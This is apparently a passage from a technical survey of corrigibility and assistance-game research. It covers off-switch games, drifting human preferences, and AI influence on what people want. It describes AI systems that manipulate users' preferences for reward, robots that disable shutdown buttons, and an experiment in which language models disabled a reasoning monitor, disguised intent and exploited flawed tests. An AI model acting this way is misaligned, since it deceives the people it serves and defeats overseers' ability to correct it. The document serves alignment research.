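|---|---|---|
| Ask without influencing her | 6 | 6 |
| Influence her, then ask | 10 − k | 2 − k |

Influencing the human produces a net gain whenever k is below 4 if we score the outcome by her later preference, but never if we score it by her earlier one. This is because the influence leads her to allow the 40 per cent of actions that she would have refused.

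If the AI is scored by her later standards, its score doesn't depend on how bad those actions were by her earlier ones. If the value in the bad cases were −50 instead of −10, asking without influence would still be worth 6, because she would refuse, and influence would still be worth 10 − k.

In both columns the AI leaves the switch working and asks permission. The theorem still holds, because asking is at least as good as acting for whatever distribution U has when the AI asks. But the theorem takes that distribution as given, and its model gives the AI no earlier move. After the influence, the human is certain to agree, so the deference gain is 10 − 10 = 0, and the AI would act without asking if asking reduced its payoff at all.

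Scoring by the earlier preference removes this incentive, but it also makes the AI ignore changes of mind that it did not cause. Carroll and colleagues examine the choice of which preference to score by in a more general model of influence on what people want.

An AI can also change what a person reports without changing what she wants. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an operator wants option 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the AI manipulates her, she reports the next option instead, with 0 following 2. An AI that knows this can shift the report back and still do what she wants. But if the operator is immune to the manipulation, shifting her report back gives her the wrong option every time. Carey and Everitt use these two cases to argue against cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. An AI in that framework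 acts on its prior about which operator it has, so it doesn't do well with both.

### Deference over many steps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with several steps to future work. Two later papers provide such games, and both build the incentive to defer into the AI's reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a one-step special case, uses a learned reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the game of Garber and colleagues to any finite number of rounds.

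The AI's utility there is a weighted sum of five parts. The part with the largest weight gives the AI +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. The others, in decreasing order of weight, reward keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are spaced so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on an earlier part. The AI therefore asks for approval even if it is certain what the human wants or the human is erratic.

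The same Markov kernel applies in every round, and the utility functions stay fixed. A preference can still change if it is part of the hidden state. The game can also include a "control meter", a number between 0 and 1 that rises as people lose control. The designer sets how much each action raises it. The AI is not allowed to choose an action that it expects to raise the meter more than doing nothing would.

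An AI would fully satisfy the first three parts if it used only true statements to make a person like its plan and then asked for approval. The low-impact part compares a set of auxiliary measures before and after each action, so it would detect the influence only if one of those measures tracked what the person wants. The control meter would detect it only if the designer had foreseen that kind of persuasion and set the meter to rise in response.

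The main multi-round theorem bounds the probability that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned the five parts imperfectly. Its conditions are much stricter than they look, because they can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. The theorem requires the safety margin of the low-impact part to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), and this margin is at most the part's weight, α₄. Here M is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B, the largest possible value of a single step of the task. Three of the other weights are larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ to be less than 1 − γ, which gives the limit of 1/9.

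An AI that meets this condition gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one, so it hardly plans ahead. The bound also grows at least ninefold with each extra round. At γ = 0.1, the factor that depends on the number of rounds is 11,111 for five rounds, so the learning errors have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. The theorem therefore gives little assurance over long periods, though a loose bound doesn't show that such an AI would fail.

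The theorem also guarantees that the human will be better off overall, provided that the average value of a safe step is never below B. Since no step can be worth more than B, every safe step would have to be worth exactly B, and the formula then allows no learning error. The single-round version allows some error whenever safe behaviour has positive value on average.

### Goals that people intend to revise

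In the off-switch game, a person can stop the AI but cannot give it a new goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) lists three reasons a goal may need revising: the designers specified it wrongly, the AI learned it wrongly, or what people want has changed. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist revision, because the AI is less likely to achieve that goal once it stops pursuing it.

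Hudson's method turns a given goal G into one that accepts revisions. It first gives the AI the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so that spending effort on preventing updates becomes a waste. It then replaces the reward. For each action, the AI receives the long-run value that the action would have under G if the AI refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a while refusing) + δ × (1 if it accepts, 0 if it refuses)

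The new goal has a discount of 0. The AI receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, so it has no incentive to influence what happens to its goal afterwards. It still considers the long-term effects of its actions, because Q_G already includes future rewards.

In a grid like the one Leike and colleagues used, a robot can press a button that disables the shutdown signal. Suppose that under the original goal, going straight to the target is worth 42 if the robot refuses to shut down and 21 on average if it accepts, while a detour to press the button is worth 38. The robot then goes straight and refuses, or takes the detour if it can't refuse. Under the transformed goal, going straight while accepting is worth 42 + δ, more than any alternative, so the robot goes straight and shuts down when asked.

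Hudson proves that this works for every goal that doesn't place value on which goal the AI has. Until the first update request, the transformed AI also does as well by G as the original would, provided that an action's effects don't depend on the AI's goal. This condition could fail if people treat the AI differently because it accepts correction, though Hudson expects such treatment to favour the AI. The transition kernel is stationary, but the state includes the AI's current goal, so a revision is an ordinary transition and people may revise the goal as often as they like.

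In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed version of the goal, that rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to cheat about as often, in 92 per cent of cases, but the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

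The method removes only one reason for influencing people. If an AI can refuse an update without losing reward, it has no reason to give up k in reward to change someone's mind just to avoid that update. But if G rewards the person's later satisfaction, as in the left-hand column of the influence table, influencing her is worth 10 − k under G even when the AI refuses all updates. The transformed reward keeps that value, so the AI will influence her whenever k is below 4, while accepting any update she sends. She could stop this by sending a goal that scores the AI differently, but after being influenced she may not want to.

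## Assistance games when the human's goal drifts or is still being learned

In the off-switch game, an AI makes one decision and can ask about it once. An assistance game covers a longer collaboration, in which the AI can also learn what a person wants by watching her act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game as one between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, although only the human knows what that reward depends on.

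### The game and its reduction

The game starts with a world state s and a reward parameter θ drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions a_H and a_R at the same time, and receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). A fixed transition kernel T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) then gives the next state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ "static" and contrast it with the "changing world state".

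Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees this will probably conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 when the robot makes 50 of each.

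Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible value of the reward parameter θ. The coordinator doesn't know θ but learns about it from the human's actions. This turns the game into a single-agent planning problem, a partially observable MDP (POMDP) with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ.

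The reduction works because the human's only private information is θ, which she observed once. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the world state and the robot's current belief about θ. In the general problem, the hidden state would have to include everything each player has ever observed.

The coordinator still has many options. At each step of a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a human and a robot each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and only the human knows which recipe she wants. With two recipes the coordinator chooses among 4² × 4 = 64 combinations, and with ten recipes among about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions. Because the human knows the full state, their method can calculate her best action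 directly from the robot's plan. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the probability of each action depends in a known way on its value to her.

### Letting the goal drift

Malik and colleagues write the probability of moving from (x, θ) to (x′, θ′), where x is the world state, as the ordinary transition probability times an indicator that equals 1 if θ′ = θ and 0 otherwise. This indicator encodes the reduction's assumption that the goal is stationary. If θ instead changes by a known exogenous law D(θ′ | θ) and the human sees each new value, replacing the indicator with D gives another POMDP with a fixed kernel and the same number of hidden states.

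The human's private information is now a growing list of her goals so far instead of a single observation. But only the current goal affects the current reward and the probabilities of later goals, so whatever the robot's policy is, she loses nothing by ignoring the earlier ones. The coordinator can therefore keep giving her a rule that depends only on the current θ, and some optimal pair of policies again depends only on the world state and the robot's belief about the current goal.

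Both players have to know D, so the human must be able to forecast changes in her own goal. If her next goal depends on more than her present one, for example on how long she has held it, the hidden state has to include that too. The game also assumes that her current preference is the one that counts, because each step's reward uses that step's θ. D could mathematically depend on the robot's actions, but the robot could then increase its reward by changing what she wants.

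Drift affects the best plan even when the reduction still holds. In the cooking game, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. If the human often changes her mind, the robot should start with the bread and meat that both recipes need and leave the rest until later.

### A belief that never settles

If θ is fixed, enough informative signals make the robot nearly certain of what the human wants, but if θ drifts, the robot may never become so. In an example constructed for this report, an assistant decides each morning whether to book a restaurant for that evening. Each day the person wants either to go out or to stay in, and her preference flips overnight with probability 0.05. A booking is worth +10 if she wants to go out and −10 if she doesn't. Each afternoon the assistant sees a signal, such as which websites she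 visits, that indicates that day's preference correctly 80 per cent of the time.

If p is the assistant's morning belief that she wants to go out, the afternoon signal "out" raises it to

b = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)),

and the possible flip overnight changes it to 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b). Repeating these two steps from an initial belief of 0.5 shows what happens when every signal is "out". The deference gain, the amount the assistant expects to gain by asking her instead of deciding alone, is 10(1 − p) as long as p is at least one half.

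| "Out" signals so far | Morning belief, fixed preference | Deference gain | Morning belief, drifting preference | Deference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 2.0 | 0.770 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.15 | 0.922 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.934 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.00001 | 0.935 | 0.66 |

Under drift, the belief never exceeds about 0.983 after a signal and falls back to about 0.935 by morning, no matter how long the run is. The gain therefore never drops below about 0.66. It is usually higher, because a fifth of the signals are wrong and a single "in" at the end of a long run raises it to about 2.5. If the preference can't change, the gain tends to 0, and even a small penalty for asking eventually stops the assistant from asking.

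Drift can therefore strengthen the case for deferring. It weakened that case in the off-switch game because the preference changed after the human had answered. Here the preference changes before the assistant asks, so her answer resolves the uncertainty that drift has created. Even a perfectly reliable answer is only 95 per cent likely to be right the next morning. Suppose there are no signals, each question takes time worth 1, and the assistant asks whenever that day's gain from asking is greater than 1. The gain is 0.5 on the first morning after an answer, 0.95 on the second and about 1.36 on the third, so the assistant asks every third day.

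An assistant that wrongly assumes a fixed preference doesn't get this benefit. After ten "out" signals, the assistant is almost certain that she wants to go out. If she then changes her mind for good, about 80 per cent of the signals are "in", and they take about 17 days on average to cancel the first ten. Until then, the assistant keeps booking tables she doesn't want and expects to gain almost nothing by asking her.

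### People who are still finding out what they want

In these games, the human always knows what she wants at the moment. But someone who has just moved to a new city may not know which restaurants she likes until she has tried them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. She faces N options whose average rewards she doesn't know. In each round, she requests one based on what she has experienced so far. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one. She experiences the reward, but the robot doesn't observe it.

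The average rewards stay fixed during the game, but the human's behaviour changes as she learns. This game therefore has a stationary reward and a non-stationary person. Chan and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall against always choosing the best option, and call a human-robot pair consistent if the average regret per round goes to 0.

Helping is easy if the human already knows the best option and only makes random slips, because the robot can pick whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays finite, however many rounds are played. If there are two options and she requests the better one 90 per cent of the time, their bound on this total is 2.5 times the difference in expected reward between the options. But for some values of the rewards, the expected regret of someone who has to learn from scratch grows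 at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows coffee gives her an average reward of 0.5, and has never tried tea, which would give her 1 on 80 per cent of days and 0 on the rest. She tries tea first and then always requests the drink with the better record. Her first cup is bad with probability 0.2, in which case she switches to coffee. If the robot resolves ties in favour of her latest request, it serves coffee from then on. She never tries tea again and loses 0.3 a day on average. Chan and colleagues prove in a similar setting that this pairing of human and robot is inconsistent.

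A different robot makes the pair consistent. It serves each option on test days that become rarer but never stop, and on all other days it serves the drink she has requested most often. The test days let her recover from her unlucky start. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who requests the option with the best record more often than any other. But the proof requires the average rewards to stay fixed. If her taste for tea could also drift, the test days would become too rare to detect the change, just as an interrupted Q-learner explores too rarely to keep up with a changing corridor.

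A person who learns badly on her own may be the easiest to help. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and she repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. Alone, she keeps spending a fixed share of her time on inferior options. But a robot can infer each reward exactly from her next request, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues also prove that, for the robot to reach a given accuracy, the human's requests must carry a minimum amount of information about which option is best. With four options, the requests must carry at least 0.8 bits for the robot to choose wrongly at most 10 per cent of the time.

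Experiments tested these results on simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. A neural network was trained to act as the robot for each type of person. The robot's help reduced regret for all four types of learner that had room to improve. With this help, the person who switches after a reward of 0 had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person act, it first tried options on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and finally acted on what it had learned.

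The robot's effect on the learner's reward depended heavily on its model of her. One simulated person chose the option with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95, and one with the wrong model of how she learned lowered it by 2.18. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their simple strategies may not represent real people. Their model also has no changing world state.

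### People who adapt to a robot

People also have to learn what a robot can do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, reverse the usual assistance game, so that the robot knows the shared reward and the human may be wrong about it. In their task, a person and a robot clear a table together. The robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle, and it cannot lift the farther bottle when that is full of water. The number of objects they clear depends on what both do:

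| Robot's action | Human clears cups | Human also moves the bin | Human also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person just clears the cups. After seeing the robot take an action, she learns the best response to that action with probability α, but learns nothing about its other actions. The payoffs stay fixed while her estimate of them changes, which Nikolaidis and colleagues describe as a changing reward function.

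With three rounds and α = 0.9, the robot should try to pick up both bottles immediately. It expects to clear nothing in the first round, 3.6 objects in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. A robot that instead assumes a person who learns anything learns the whole table at once starts with the nearest bottle, because this clears one object and, under that assumption, teaches her just as much. But if she has learned only about the nearest bottle, the robot's attempt at both bottles in the second round fails, and the expected total is 4.6.

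Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both models on 60 people. Teams with the partial-learning model cleared 42 per cent more objects when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52 per cent more when it was told after each round. The assumed α was somewhat too high in the first condition, where 73 per cent of people with the partial-learning robot gave the best response in the second round and all of them did in the third.

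Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that a robot can plan efficiently if it can observe what the human has learned. Once she has learned the best response to some action, the robot should keep using the most rewarding action that she understands. This result assumes that α is known and that she never forgets. They note that α depends on the task and the people, and their participants all came from a university campus.

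A person's behaviour can also change without any change in her goals or knowledge. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a human walks through a maze to a target that an AI doesn't know, while the AI decides which doors to unlock. Her route depends on which doors are open, so each layout gives the AI new information about where she is going. The method keeps only the reward functions that explain her behaviour in every episode so far. If the target moved between episodes, the method could rule out the current target because that target failed to explain an old route.

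### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with at most about 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game in a Minecraft-like world where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

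The policy-gradient method PPO produced assistants that built little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards, which made it hard to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the block in each cell of the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

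The goal stays fixed within each episode because the game draws one house at the start and scores every action against it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the human model on 18 recorded episodes from five people, combined it with planning so that it built at a human pace, and then froze it while the assistant trained. Some of their human models use information from earlier steps, so they can represent a person whose behaviour changes during an episode. But the model is not updated as the assistant improves, whereas a real user might keep learning.

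Participants in the study corrected the assistant. When someone broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. This is evidence that the assistant revises its beliefs about a fixed plan. If someone had decided halfway through that she wanted a lower wall, removing them might also have been right, but the assistant would still have treated the blocks she placed earlier as evidence of her current goal.

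Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how assistance games could train language models. One model would play a user with a task described in a dataset, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This setup too would fix the goal before the conversation starts. The assistant could learn to ask what a user wants, but it would never train with a user who discovers halfway through that she wants something else.

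### When nobody knows the law of change

Nobody knows the law by which a person's goals change, which is an objection to adding drift to these models. Assuming the wrong law can undo the benefit. If the restaurant assistant assumes that her preference flips with probability 0.01 when the true figure is 0.05, it estimates the deference gain after a long run of "out" signals at 0.13 instead of 0.66. If the penalty for asking is 0.3, it will stop asking when it should continue.

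One reply is to make the flip rate part of the hidden state, so that the assistant can learn it from how often the signals reverse. The reduction still applies, by the same argument as before, if the assistant starts with a set of candidate rates that includes the true one. But the rate must then be fixed or change by a known law, so this approach still relies on a stationarity assumption, now about the rate or how it changes.

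An assistant may also do well enough with a roughly correct model of how the person learns. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people learning to cross a grid and had an observer infer which of 25 reward functions they had. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed the person was not learning gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected from random guessing. An observer that knew the person was learning, but had the wrong value for one parameter of the learning rule, usually gave the true function at least 20 per cent. But in the experiments of Chan and colleagues, a robot that assumed the wrong type of learning rule often did harm. The evidence is more encouraging for errors in a parameter than for errors in the type of rule, and all of it comes from simulated people with fixed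 rewards.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, do not need a law for how the human's preferences change. In each round of their game, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the shared reward. The preferences may change in any way from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The assistant does not have to forecast them, because the human can signal her current preference each round. The two do have to learn a code, meaning which action she uses for each preference and how the assistant responds to it.

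Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players and compare their total reward with that of the best fixed code. Over T rounds, the algorithms guarantee the pair a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that reward, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore approaches 0 as T grows. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

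This answers the objection, but for a different game. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the reduction of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it learns only from what the human does. Actions also don't affect later states. And the human has to follow an algorithm designed for the purpose, which rarely changes her code so that the assistant can keep up.

The guarantee also fails if preferences can respond to earlier play. Suppose there are three preferences, the human has only two actions with which to signal them, and both players are rewarded when the assistant identifies the right one. A fixed code for the two most common preferences succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. But in every round, whatever the players have learned, there is at least one preference that the assistant would identify with probability one half or less. An adversary who knows the players' strategies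 can always choose that preference, so they fall behind the best fixed code by at least one-sixth of a point per round on average. With five preferences and four signals, they also fall just short of the 63 per cent standard. The proof relies on an adversary who always picks the worst preference for the players, and people's preferences rarely change that way. It therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to an assistant, but one may still be possible for the ways people's preferences actually respond.

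## Rewards that the AI can change

An AI that changes what a person wants also changes the standard by which she will judge it. Even if it always knows exactly what she currently wants, her earlier and later preferences may call for different actions. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with dynamic-reward MDPs. They assume that the AI knows every set of preferences a person could develop and how its own actions would affect them, so the difficulties they find don't come from the AI's ignorance.

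### Optimal by whose preferences?

A dynamic-reward MDP adds a set of reward parameters θ to an ordinary decision process, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). A fixed kernel T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) governs how both the state and the preferences θ change.

In this model, θ covers anything about a person that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods. Someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten hasn't really changed her mind about breakfast. But methods that learn rewards from human feedback also capture the effects of hunger, moods and mistakes, and the model treats any effects they don't separate from preferences as changes in reward.

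A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ, with the same θ scoring every step regardless of what the person wants at the time. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his ordinary views at the next step. He scores its actions like this:

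| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob's ordinary preferences favour never showing him conspiracy theories, but his preferences as a conspiracy theorist favour always showing them, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary views and the AI plans three steps ahead. If the AI scores each step by his preferences at that step, showing him the theories every time is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so under this real-time scoring the AI shows him the theories only if it plans more than two steps ahead. If it scores every step by his final preferences, showing him the theories is worth 300 over three steps and is better than doing nothing even over a single step. If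 it scores every step by his initial preferences, showing him the theories is worth −300 over three steps, so the AI does nothing.

Scoring by initial preferences looks safe here only because Bob started with his ordinary views. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and would push him back if he recovered. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he is.

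Exogenous drift can weaken the AI's incentive to influence Bob without removing it. Suppose that Bob returns to his ordinary views with probability p at each step, even while the AI keeps showing him the theories. Under real-time scoring, showing them at every step then gives a long-run average reward of 100(1 − p) − 100p per step, which is more than the 10 for doing nothing when p is below 0.45.

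Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time scoring when a change of preference is permanent. It covers finite, deterministic processes with two possible sets of preferences. If the AI can earn a higher average reward afterwards than it ever could without the change, it will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any initial loss.

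Real-time scoring can lead the AI to act against a person's preferences even when her preferences before and after being influenced agree. In another of their examples, a person gives the AI 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her again. Both sets of preferences favour doing nothing by 5 points, so there is no normative ambiguity. But the AI influences her at every step except the last, because keeping her influenced earns 20 a step and never influencing her earns 5.

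### Putting the preferences into the state

If the state is the pair (s, θ), T is an ordinary stationary kernel. But an ordinary MDP also needs a single reward for each step, and when the AI first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the model gives two, −100 and 100. Real-time scoring picks one by using the current θ, but it leads the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule U that scores a whole history of states, preferences and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Their construction puts the history into the state and gives all the reward at the end. The theorem takes U as given, so it doesn't show how to choose U. It is also of little use for learning, because a whole history never recurs.

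One objection is that a person has a single true reward function, which already determines how her changing tastes should count. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a related view in 1977, arguing that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in people's circumstances, not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists, but reply that an AI couldn't find it even if it did. People give biased and inconsistent feedback, and an AI cannot in general infer both their biases and their preferences from their behaviour. Their preferences will therefore still appear to change, and designers will still have to choose among them.

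### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Objective | What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's reward by the person's preferences at that step | The AI changes her preferences to ones that give it more reward |
| Final reward | The reward for all steps by her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI has even more freedom to influence her |
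| Initial reward | The reward for all steps by her preferences at the start | The AI may lock those preferences in, or satisfy them in ways she later hates |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step's reward by the preferences she would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | The AI won't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
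| Myopic reward | The next step's reward by her current preferences | The AI is less capable, and still uses influence that works immediately |
| Privileged reward | The reward for all steps by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the right set, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences she could reach, and no other such policy may be better by one set and as good by all | Often only inaction qualifies |

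An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how an AI can change someone's preferences while serving the original ones. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless an AI encourages him. An AI that maximises his initial reward therefore encourages him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 a step, but the AI keeps encouraging him. Maximising natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Maximising privileged reward also gives this result if the designer privileges the ambition.

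Designers may use these objectives without having chosen them. A recommender system trained on clicks roughly maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, or myopic reward if each answer does.

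Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all require a definition of what it means for the AI to do nothing, which can be hard to give. Researchers who study the influence of social media, for example, have compared a platform's feed to a reverse chronological feed, random recommendations, and no platform at all.

### Shorter planning horizons

An AI that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and no AI can learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people, but it can create others, because some influence increases reward immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a recommender with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's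 motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might let a recommender learn that making users addicted increases its reward.

In one of their examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is then optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal for exactly the odd horizons.

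It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Each choice looks myopic, but the prediction includes what the user will watch later, which depends on later recommendations. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on new data and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender approaches the policy that long-term planning would have chosen. (Real recommenders are messier, and Carroll and colleagues note that their environments are likely to be non-stationary.)

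### An impossibility theorem or a set of examples?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. The finding covers these eight objectives and a handful of small examples, which they describe as proofs that each objective can fail. They say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

A single example can show that an objective permits bad influence, if the reader agrees that the influence is bad. It is harder to show by example that an objective is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues rate each objective's behaviour in five examples. Constrained real-time reward never gets a bad mark, although it chooses inaction in all five. ParetoUD chooses inaction in four, and they find its choice in the fifth hard to assess. In a separate example, someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and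 staying stuck is the worst outcome under all her possible preferences, so ParetoUD lets the AI encourage either career. How restrictive ParetoUD would be in practice depends on how often a person's possible preferences conflict, which can't be measured with invented examples.

ParetoUD has a structural weakness, because it rules out a plan if the person would dislike it under any set of preferences they could reach. It would therefore allow a more persuasive AI to do less. If an AI were persuasive enough to make someone dislike any plan it might follow, ParetoUD would rule out every plan except inaction, even if the AI would never use that power.

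The closest thing to a general result comes from a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI ought to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no rule that considers only the model's structure and numbers can be right about both, because it has to treat them identically.

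This argument applies to every possible rule of that kind, but one can reject its premises. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable. A richer model could also record something that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the AI told the truth. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will find it very hard to include everything morally relevant in the model.

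None of these failures depends on assuming that the law of preference change is stationary. A model that also allowed the law to change over time would still include stationary laws as special cases, so the same counterexamples would apply.

### Learning processes that an AI can rig

In the examples so far, the AI changes the person. It may also be able to affect what it learns about its goal, even if the person stays the same. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h.

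The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or its probabilities, and the AI can only discover them. Formally, some distribution P(R | μ) must exist such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the environments that the AI considers possible. The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the AI follows. Otherwise it is riggable.

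Suppose a child will adopt the career that the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals the same, already settled answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is independently as likely to say one as the other, the process is unriggable, because each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its career.

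Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues' main theorem proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments, but this set gives the same probabilities for what the AI will observe.

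The equivalent process can have strange reward functions. If B and D are the banker and doctor rewards, the equivalent process with independent parents assigns 1.5B − 0.5D to the world where both parents say "banker", and 0.5B + 0.5D to a world where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, so the average reward is B, as in the original process.

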